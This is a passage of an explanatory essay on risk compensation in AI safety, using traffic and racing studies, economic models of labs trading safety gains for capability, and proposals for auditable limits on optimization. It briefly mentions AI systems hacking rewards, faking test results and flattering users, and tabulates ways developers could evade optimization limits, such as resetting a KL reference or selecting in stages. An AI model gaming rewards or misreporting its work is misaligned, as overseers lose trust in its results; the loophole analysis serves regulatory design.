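*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019. Where police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, the laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among occupants. The main estimates showed no rise in deaths outside cars, though a few alternative calculations did. For example, when states were weighted by population, three of four estimates showed more of these deaths after states tightened an existing law. Drivers may therefore have compensated somewhat, but this is good evidence that it didn't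 cancel the benefit.

State comparisons also avoid a problem with much other research on car safety. Maheshri and Winston (2026) point out in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that police records cover only trips that ended in a crash, so they omit the crashes that drivers avoided. Controlled experiments have a different weakness, because drivers who face no physical or financial danger have little reason to trade safety for speed.

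Professional racing comes closer to a controlled experiment with real danger. In NASCAR, the American stock-car series, the cars are similar and every driver must use the same rules' safety equipment. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found strong evidence that drivers took more risks as the cars became safer. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), the study covered races from 1972 to 1993 and found that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. The pattern also held among five drivers with long careers, so it didn't come only from newcomers.

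Suppose a 10% improvement means that each accident is 10% less likely to injure someone, and suppose accidents rise by 2%. Injuries then fall to 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of their old level, so the drivers have used up about a fifth of the safety gain.

A safety measure may benefit some people while exposing others to new risk. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a rule requiring NASCAR drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. The rule almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased, as did the danger to spectators and pit crews.

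Grabiszewski and Horenstein (2023), in *Unraveling the Peltzman Effect*, dispute this kind of finding. In data from iRacing, an online racing simulator, safety measures seemed to backfire only when the analysis did not account for driver skill. Other racing studies may have the same flaw, although following the same five drivers partly controls for skill. A simulator can't injure anyone, though, so it is a poor place to study how drivers respond to physical danger.

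Together, these studies suggest that people usually give up part of a safety gain, and that how much they give up depends on what they can get in return.

### A model with one developer

A simple economic model shows how a developer could give back more than the whole gain. Suppose a developer is deciding how capable a system to deploy, and call the capability C. People outside the company have already done an amount S of safety work, which could include building a better reward. The system either causes a catastrophe or doesn't, and the chance that it doesn't is

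survival = e^(−C/S)

At C = 0 there is no risk. More capability lowers survival and more safety work raises it.

Let a catastrophe be worth zero to the developer, and let life without AI be worth k. If there is no catastrophe, each unit of capability adds one unit of value. The developer then chooses C to maximize

e^(−C/S) · (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer should keep increasing C until the two rates are equal, which gives

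C = S − k

or C = 0 if S is smaller than k. The table shows the results for k = 1. In the last column, something prevents the developer from raising C above 1.

| Safety work, S | Developer's choice of C | Survival | Survival with C limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

When safety work (S) doubles from 2 to 4, the developer triples capability (C), and survival falls from 0.61 to 0.47. Survival depends only on the ratio C/S, so doubling capability would have kept it the same. But the developer wants to double the total value at stake, C + k, where k is the value of life without AI. Since k stays at 1, capability has to rise from 1 to 3 to bring the total from 2 to 4.

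Safety work reduces how much safety a developer must give up for each unit of capability. Before the improvement, a developer who wanted a 61% chance of survival could have one unit of capability, and afterwards it can have two at the same chance. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper might buy more carrots and more potatoes, or more carrots and fewer potatoes. The developer here makes the second kind of choice and ends up with more capability and less safety than before.

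The developer's choice makes sense because its expected value rises from 1.21 to 1.89, compared with 1.56 if it had left capability at 1. But a catastrophe is now more likely, even though the safety work was meant to prevent one.

The numbers depend on the survival formula, and many others are possible. If survival is instead 1 − (C/S)², small amounts of capability add very little risk. Doubling S from 2 to 4 then moves the best choice of C from 0.87 to 2, and survival still falls, from 0.81 to 0.75, though by much less than under the first formula.

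The model also assumes that the developer knows about the safety work before choosing C. If the developer has already settled on C = 1 and S then doubles, survival rises to 0.78 until the developer can adjust C. The model leaves out the possibility that a developer responds by doing less safety work of its own because others have done more.

### What a held limit changes

With capability limited to 1, the same doubling of safety work raises survival from 0.61 to 0.78. At S = 2 the limit makes no difference, because the developer doesn't want to exceed it. The limit matters only when the improvement gives the developer a reason to raise capability above 1.

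This also makes a voluntary limit hard to keep. After the improvement, the developer in the model would give up 0.33 units of expected value by staying at C = 1, and further safety work increases that loss. A developer that cares only about the quantities in the formula will therefore raise the limit. To keep it, the developer needs a reason that the formula omits, such as harm to other people that k doesn't include, or doubt about whether S has doubled.

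C stands for capability in general, and stronger optimization is only one way to raise it. A developer can also train a larger model, give it more tools or deploy it to more people. For example, a company might keep its assistant at best-of-10 after improving the reward model, as in the first example, but then decide that the assistant is reliable enough to make payments for customers. The company would then have used up some of the safety gain without optimizing any harder. The figure of 0.78 applies only if the company limits these other increases too.

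### When compensation is weak

People have less reason to give up safety when extra risk would gain them little. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be few crashes. Early safety improvements made flying popular and so allowed more crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer without prompting pilots to fly recklessly, since reckless flying would gain passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a slightly cheaper ticket. In a NASCAR race, driving slightly faster can decide who wins, which may be why drivers there seem to respond to safety improvements by taking more extra risk than drivers on ordinary roads do.

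The model shows the same pattern if the benefits of capability level off. Suppose capability C adds 1 − e^(−C) units of value instead of C, so it can never add more than one unit. With k = 1 and the original survival formula, the best choice becomes C = log((S + 1)/2).

| Safety work, S | Developer's choice of C | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
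| 8 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 2.14 | 0.87 |

The developer never stops responding to safety work, but beyond about S = 4 the response is too small to cancel the benefit.

A developer near the peak of the best-of-n curve is in a similar position to the airline. In the earlier example, raising the limit after one improvement added only about 4% to gold reward, so there was little reason to raise it. After five improvements, keeping the limit gave up 45% of the possible gold reward, so the temptation to raise it would be much stronger. Compensation that looks negligible after one better reward model may therefore become serious after several.

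The result also depends on how the developer values life without AI. If k = 0, the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe. It sets C equal to S, so survival is always 0.37 however much safety work anyone does. The developer offsets the safety gain completely, as it would if a better reward model made errors a tenth as common and it moved from best-of-10 to best-of-100. If k = −1, the developer considers life without AI even worse than a catastrophe, and doubling S from 2 to 4 raises survival from 0.22 to 0.29.

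Someone dying of a disease that only advanced AI could cure might have a k near zero. But a low k doesn't make anyone else safer, because the developers whose risk-taking responds least to safety work were already taking the most risk. At S = 4, survival is 0.47 with k = 1, 0.37 with k = 0 and 0.29 with k = −1.

Finally, the developer responds to the risk it perceives, which may differ from the actual risk. Building Speed reports that when Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal. The most likely explanation is that drivers were more careful until the new arrangement felt familiar.

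A developer who doesn't notice an improvement won't compensate for it. If S doubles from 2 to 4 but the developer still believes it is 2, capability stays at 1 and survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78. If the developer believes S has doubled when it hasn't, capability rises to 3 and survival falls to 0.22. This second error is a danger with reward models because they can become more accurate on held-out comparisons without becoming safer.

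More safety work can still lower survival when the developer's bias is constant. Suppose the developer always thinks people have done twice as much safety work as they really have. The developer then takes far too much risk throughout, and with k = 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers survival from 0.22 to 0.17.

### Whether safety research can backfire

Some people who work on AI risk have concluded from this reasoning that technical safety research could increase total risk, even if every technique works as advertised. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a given model more reliable, so it may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have. Research on better rewards could do the same. Total risk would rise if companies responded by taking on more risk than the research removed.

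The model shows that more than complete compensation is possible, but not that it is likely. The developer must prefer life without AI to a catastrophe, which is surely the usual case, and capability must be well below the level the developer would choose if safety were no concern.

Critics doubt the second condition. They argue that AI companies hardly hold back at all, so safety research can't lead them to hold back less. If money, computing power or technical knowledge limits capability instead, the developer is in the last column of the first table, and safety work only makes the system safer.

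The cases in the previous section suggest that developers show at least some restraint. DeepSeek cut short its training on a reward that its model could hack, and Anthropic resumed most of its paused training only once it had a new monitor. The monitor allowed training that Anthropic would otherwise have delayed, which is a kind of compensation. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this cancelled the monitor's benefit, and it may well not have.

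A developer might also hold back far more than companies do today if a future system offered enormous benefits but carried a large risk of catastrophe. Safety research could then lead the developer to relax more of its restraint, at the time when mistakes would do the most harm.

Another reply is that much safety research measures danger instead of reducing it. A good test of dangerous behavior leaves S unchanged but can correct a developer's estimate of S. In the model, a developer who thinks S is 4 when it is 2 chooses C = 3. If the developer learns the true value, it lowers capability to 1, and the probability of survival rises from 0.22 to 0.61. Shared evidence may also stop the most optimistic of several developers from going ahead alone.

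The traffic evidence is also somewhat reassuring, since safety measures usually help when researchers measure their effects. Defenders of the backfire argument answer that compensation takes time. Drivers have to notice that their cars are safer before they change their habits, and an AI company may take years to build the larger system that a safety technique makes acceptable. But for seat belts, the benefit didn't fade. In one analysis, Anderson and colleagues found that the stricter laws were associated with about 5% fewer occupant deaths in the first year and about 9% fewer after four or more years.

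Seat belts may be a poor guide to AI, however, because an ordinary driver gains little by speeding to work. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is a closer comparison. It makes fast driving easier as well as safer, and a better reward likewise makes an AI system more useful as well as safer. IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* reports that drivers are substantially more likely to speed when using it, though this may be because they switch it on where speeding is easy.

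How much a developer compensates for a safety gain therefore depends partly on the kind of safety work. A developer is least tempted to compensate when the work makes the system it already planned to deploy much safer but doesn't do the same for a far more capable one. The stricter checks that Thaman tested on finished models may be like this, because a developer who expects more capable models to get around them has little reason to train harder. A reward model that stays reliable under ten times as much selection is more valuable, but it also makes the developer much more tempted to use up the safety gain by optimizing harder.

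## Competition between developers, and rules that could hold a limit

Even a developer with no rivals may give up part of a safety gain to get more capability. Competition adds another reason to do so, because a developer may lose customers if its rivals use better rewards to optimize harder and it doesn't.

### A race to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team is as happy for a rival to succeed as to succeed itself, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

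Suppose none of the n teams knows how skilled anyone is, and all choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more than letting a rival win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when s·e/μ = 1/n, so

s = μ/(e·n)

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time, while five teams cause one 80% of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and five still cause a disaster 60% of the time.

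Teams that know each other's skill can be more likely to cause a disaster. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two such teams cause one two-thirds of the time, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety sharply to stay in front.

This model can't represent a better reward, because its teams always trade safety for speed at the same rate. To see what happens when that rate improves, we need a model in which it can change.

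### When a safety improvement changes nothing

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues built a model of competition between developers, which the research group Modeling Cooperation turned into a web app. Each developer in the model picks a level of performance, and higher performance brings more risk. A safety breakthrough lets developers keep their old performance at lower risk or get more performance at the old risk. Since each wants to beat the others, they may all choose more performance, and the breakthrough can then leave total safety unchanged.

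A simplified version with made-up formulas shows how. Two developers choose performance levels p and q between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most that anyone can achieve. The first wins with probability p/(p + q), and its system is then safe with probability 1 − kp, where k is how steeply safety falls as performance rises. Only a safe win is worth anything, so this developer maximizes

p/(p + q) · (1 − kp)

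When the two developers have equal performance p, a small increase in one developer's performance raises its chance of winning at a proportional rate of 1/(2p). It also lowers the chance of a safe result, 1 − kp, at a proportional rate of k/(1 − kp). These rates are equal at p = 1/(3k), where the chance of a safe result is 2/3 for any k.

| Steepness, k | Performance each chooses | Chance of a safe result |
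|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.33 | 1.00 | 67% |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 90% |

The developers offset every safety improvement until they reach the highest performance available. After that, they can't trade extra safety for more performance, so further improvements reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation reaches the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when developers care least about safety, because reckless developers are already at the limit of what they can build.

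In Trager and colleagues' model, as in the single-developer model, a safety improvement can increase total risk. But this happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula for who wins, and Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice. Improvements that don't carry over to higher performance reduce risk, as they do with a single developer.

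However, the model assumes that safety work never raises the highest achievable performance. Better rewards probably do, since developers can train on them for longer. In that case, Modeling Cooperation predicts that even developers already at the limit would compensate somewhat, though less than developers far below it.

Suppose, in the same made-up formulas, that an improvement cuts k from 1 to 0.5. A developer who holds the limit stays at its old performance of 0.33, while one who raises the limit picks whatever performance is best for itself.

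| | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | Chance of a safe result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0.42 | 0.42 | 83% |
| Only A holds | 0.31 | 0.45 | 77% |
| Both raise | 0.33 | 0.33 | 67% |

Developers A and B both do better if both hold the limit on optimization than if both raise it. But if A holds, B gains by raising, and once B has raised, A gains by raising too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so developers who care only about their own payoffs have a reason to want a rule that binds them both.

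### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimated how much such a rule could achieve. The model covers the period between an AI system that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Another 5% always goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, a lab that reaches the end of this period earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

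| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab restrains itself | 0.06%, rivals 35% | not reported | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When only one lab restrains itself, it achieves 27% of the risk reduction that the same restraint would bring as a rule for all labs. Its rivals slow down, from 50% to 35%, but they still have two frontiers of their own to advance.

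To see why labs race, let r be the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. A common rule accepts another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least r. (A cumulative hazard of H means a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).) A lab racing against N − 1 others needs a reduction of

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where κ is how much each month's lead improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%, or 33 times as much. Multiplying r by N reflects the fact that each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The rest is competition for the prize.

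Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on research, and set κ so that labs in the model would choose that share. The model therefore estimates what a rule would change if labs raced this fast, and doesn't predict that they will. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs choose the assumed research share, so the calculation can't be done.

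The model also gives an estimate of risk compensation under competition. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and the labs don't react, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. In the model, however, the labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. That is far less than the complete offset in the trade-off model, so the estimate of how much competition erodes a safety gain depends heavily on how the race is modeled.

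### Pacing without a government

Self-interested firms might also slow down without a rule. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while a safety threshold rises steadily. There is no danger while both stay at or below the threshold, but if either exceeds it, both risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When that risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can instead advance together as fast as the threshold rises. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can sustain itself.

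In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is constant above the threshold. Suppose racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. By pacing, the firms give up half of that growth, so they do better to pace if the disaster risk is at least 5% a year. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, they give up only a fifth of the growth, and a risk of 2% a year is enough. Faster safety progress therefore reduces the growth that firms give up by pacing, which is the opposite of its effect in the trade-off model. But when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh found that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

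Firms that pace in this way still use every safety gain to increase capability, raising the limit as fast as safety allows and keeping no margin. This has no downside in the model because everyone can see where the threshold is. A developer that has to guess where its proxy fails would need to stay some way below its estimate.

Pacing also depends on each firm seeing what the other is doing. If firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, one can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain.

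### An experiment with people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. The study analyzed the choices of 338 participants, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing one competitor and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount.

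| Player's choice | Payoff if the rival chooses Safe | Payoff if the rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

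Players often chose Unsafe even when it made little sense. If both players choose Unsafe for nine rounds, each earns 68 units if no setback occurs, compared with 59 if both choose Safe. With a maximum setback risk of 90%, the expected payoff from those nine Unsafe rounds is under 7 units, yet players in that group chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was also 56% when the maximum risk was 60%, and 64% when it was 10%.

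Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. For example, a player who chose Safe in the last round might have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had also chosen Safe. The fitted model estimates that this chance would rise to about 65% if the rival had chosen Unsafe.

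The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would move a player's chance of choosing it from 50% to 57%. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being further behind was to lower the odds of choosing Unsafe again.

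The experiment also gives a rough measure of risk compensation. A winner who played Unsafe at the average rate faced a 33% chance of a setback with the 60% maximum and a 6% chance with the 10% maximum. The lower-risk group played Unsafe more often, but this cancelled only about 3% of the possible reduction in risk. However, the researchers ran that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Players also had only two speeds. Those who felt safer could choose Unsafe more often but couldn't go faster than one and a half steps, so the rules worked like a fixed limit on optimization.

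Real developers also endanger other people, whereas a setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk. This difference should have made the players more careful than companies would be, but they were risking only a few pounds, which may have had the opposite effect.

### When customers reward restraint

All of these models assume that safety puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race, which may often be false. Customers don't want a coding agent that fakes its test results, and a company that sells one may lose them to a more careful rival. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, call the performance that a developer gives up for safety a safety tax. They note that the tax can be zero or negative if buyers only value safe systems. For example, few people would buy a fast self-driving car that often crashed.

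Some of the earlier cases fit this view. OpenAI quickly withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, and Claude Opus 4.5 did well on Thaman's standard tasks without using any exploits. A developer that held its limit after improving a reward might likewise have the more dependable product and win customers with it.

How much this helps depends on how often customers find out. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which developers who skip precautions may be exposed, after which nobody adopts their products. We can combine that assumption with the payoffs in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where, against a Safe rival, Unsafe earns 2.4 units in a round and Safe earns 1. If exposure wipes out the 2.4, Safe earns more on average in that round only when the chance of exposure is above 58%. The chance could easily be that high for a broken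 product, but probably not for a reply that does harm once in a million times, at least not before the developer had won the market.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI companies in general. Fierce competition should lead them to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, because this kind of safety is hard to separate from product quality. But the paper argues that they neglect the forward-looking research needed to address catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities.

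Customers also can't see a safety margin. An assistant whose training stopped well short of the point where its reward model fails looks much like one whose training stopped just before it, and the second may score slightly higher on benchmarks. Competition can therefore hurt a developer that optimizes past that point, but it gives developers little reason to stop well before it.

### What existing rules require

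In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the most recent attempt to restrain the leading companies together. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to have internal controls that monitor its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The Accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

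In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. It could still reduce risk if its audits led companies to do more safety work. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the labs would also raise their research share to 75%. Adding a common rule on research would lower the chance to 4%. The model doesn't estimate how well the audits would work.

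State laws focus on disclosure. According to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these requirements limits how hard a developer may optimize against a reward.

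A developer could still write such a limit into its own framework. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its published framework, which would give the limit some legal force. But the developer could remove the limit by rewriting the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons. The law would mainly make it harder to drop the limit quietly.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to the idea of a safety margin. Under it, companies with the most capable models are asked to define how much risk is acceptable and to leave a margin for errors in their tests and weaknesses in their safeguards. But the margin applies to the model's estimated risk, so a company can meet it by improving its safeguards without limiting optimization. The EU and California also use computing power to decide which models their rules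 cover, but crossing those thresholds brings extra duties and doesn't require a company to stop.

### What a limit on optimization could specify

A regulator that wanted to hold optimization at a fixed level could choose among several measures, each with its own loophole.

| Limit on | What an auditor could check | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from a fixed original model | Both models' probabilities for replies to the auditor's own prompts | Treating an already optimized model as the original |
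| Training steps | Training logs and saved checkpoints | Larger batches or bigger updates |
| Candidates per answer | The software that runs the model | Selecting in several stages |
| Compute for reinforcement learning | Records of chip use | More efficient training, or moving the work to another stage |

KL divergence is the most direct measure of how far a model has moved, but the rule has to fix the starting point. Otherwise a developer can reset the reference policy during training, which returns the measured divergence to zero. It could also train a fresh model on a large set of examples written by an optimized one. The new model would learn much of the optimized behavior without any reinforcement learning, and the developer could present it as the starting point. An auditor would need to trace where the training data came from as well as compare the two models.

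The measured distance also depends on the choice of prompts. If a model moves 200 nats on 1% of prompts and doesn't move on the rest, its average is only 2 nats. Distances that large do occur, since one of Xu and colleagues' models moved 193 nats when they trained it without a KL penalty. So the auditor should choose the prompts, keep them secret, and apply the limit to each kind of request separately instead of to the overall average. Even then, the auditor couldn't tell from the distance whether the model had moved toward correct answers or toward hacks.

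Training steps are easy to count, but a developer can fit more training into each one. DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated 512 answers at each of its 10,400 steps. A developer could generate the same 5.3 million answers in 1,040 steps by making each batch ten times as large, though the model might learn less from each answer. A rule limiting the number of steps would therefore also have to fix the batch size, the learning rate and the algorithm, and developers have legitimate reasons to change all three.

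A cap on candidates works for best-of-n only if it counts every reply drawn. Under a cap of ten, a developer could run best-of-10 ten times and then pick the best of the ten winners, which is the same as best-of-100. It could also train the model to imitate the winners of best-of-10 and then pick the best of ten replies from the new model, which would also equal best-of-100 if the imitation were perfect. An auditor who looked only at the final selection would see ten candidates in both cases.

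Compute is probably the easiest of the four to audit. Chips and electricity leave records, and developers already have to estimate their training compute to know whether some laws apply to them. California's threshold counts reinforcement learning along with the original training run. But compute is only loosely related to optimization pressure. If a new algorithm learns twice as much from each calculation, the same compute budget allows twice as much optimization. A model ten times as large uses roughly ten times as much compute per answer, so a fixed budget would restrict large models far more than small ones. A developer could also filter its pretraining text with the reward model and report that compute as pretraining.

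A regulator could, for instance, cap compute and also check KL divergence on a sample of prompts. The KL check would then catch a developer that got around the compute cap with a better algorithm. Someone would still have to decide when a better reward justifies a higher limit, and developers will have a commercial reason to argue for raising it.

### What competitors need to see

A limit also has to be visible enough that each developer believes the others are keeping it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each develop until they decide to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will develop past a certain point. If they find out slowly, both may race forever, which makes a disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks the other will probably never stop.

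In this model, when firms have moderate trust in each other, somewhat faster detection can keep either from stopping first, because each loses little by waiting for the other. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. An annual audit like the one in Illinois would probably be too slow to reassure a competitor, because a developer could break a limit and release the resulting model well before the next audit.

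Publishing more can also provoke competitors. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a lab that finds a dangerous capability in its own system and can warn the public. The warning helps people defend themselves, but a rival may take it as a sign that the lab is ahead and speed up in response. Labs with the most to lose from this are the most likely to keep quiet. In the model, adding a confidential channel makes the rival less likely to speed up after each public warning.

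Optimization limits raise the same problem, because a developer that published its KL distances and reward-model accuracy to show that it was keeping its word would also reveal to competitors how good its reward model was. An auditor could instead see the full figures and publish only whether the developer had stayed within the limit. Gan considers complete openness as an alternative. In Gan's model, if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace of the common rule without enforcement. Real labs publish late and keep some work private, and either practice brings back some of the racing.

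### A precedent from banking

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem. A bank must hold capital, money from its owners that can absorb losses, in proportion to the riskiness of its loans and other assets. Large banks may estimate that risk with their own statistical models. If a better model gives a lower estimate than the standard formula, the bank can hold less capital and lend more. But the bank profits from a low estimate even if it is wrong.

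The Basel III output floor, which the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agreed in 2017, limits how far a bank can lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure the standard formulas give. Suppose the formulas give $100 billion and the bank's own models give $60 billion. At the basic requirement of 8%, the bank would need $4.8 billion of capital under its own models, but the floor raises this to $5.8 billion. If the bank improves its models and the estimate drops to $50 billion, it must still hold $5.8 billion.

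A regulator could treat a safety margin like bank capital. Suppose a standard test gives a reward model an estimated failure point of 10 nats and a required margin of 4, so the developer has to stop at 6. The developer could present evidence that a smaller margin is enough. If the rules set a floor at 72.5% of the standard margin, the developer could reduce its margin to 2.9 nats and train to 7.1, but no further, however good the evidence looked. Developers would still have some incentive to improve their measurements, and a mistaken or self-serving estimate could do only limited damage.

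The comparison with bank capital rules has weak points. Regulators built the standard formulas from decades of bank records on which loans went bad, but nobody has a standard test for where a reward model fails. A floor also removes part of the incentive to improve. A bank already at the floor can't lower its capital requirement by showing that its assets are safer, and it may prefer riskier assets that the formulas treat the same way. A developer at the floor might also stop investing in better rewards, or look for kinds of optimization that a standard test doesn't measure.

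Competition has affected the banking rule as well. In January 2025, the Bank of England postponed the UK's version of the reforms by a year, to January 2027. It cited uncertainty about when the United States would adopt them, and the competitiveness of British banks.
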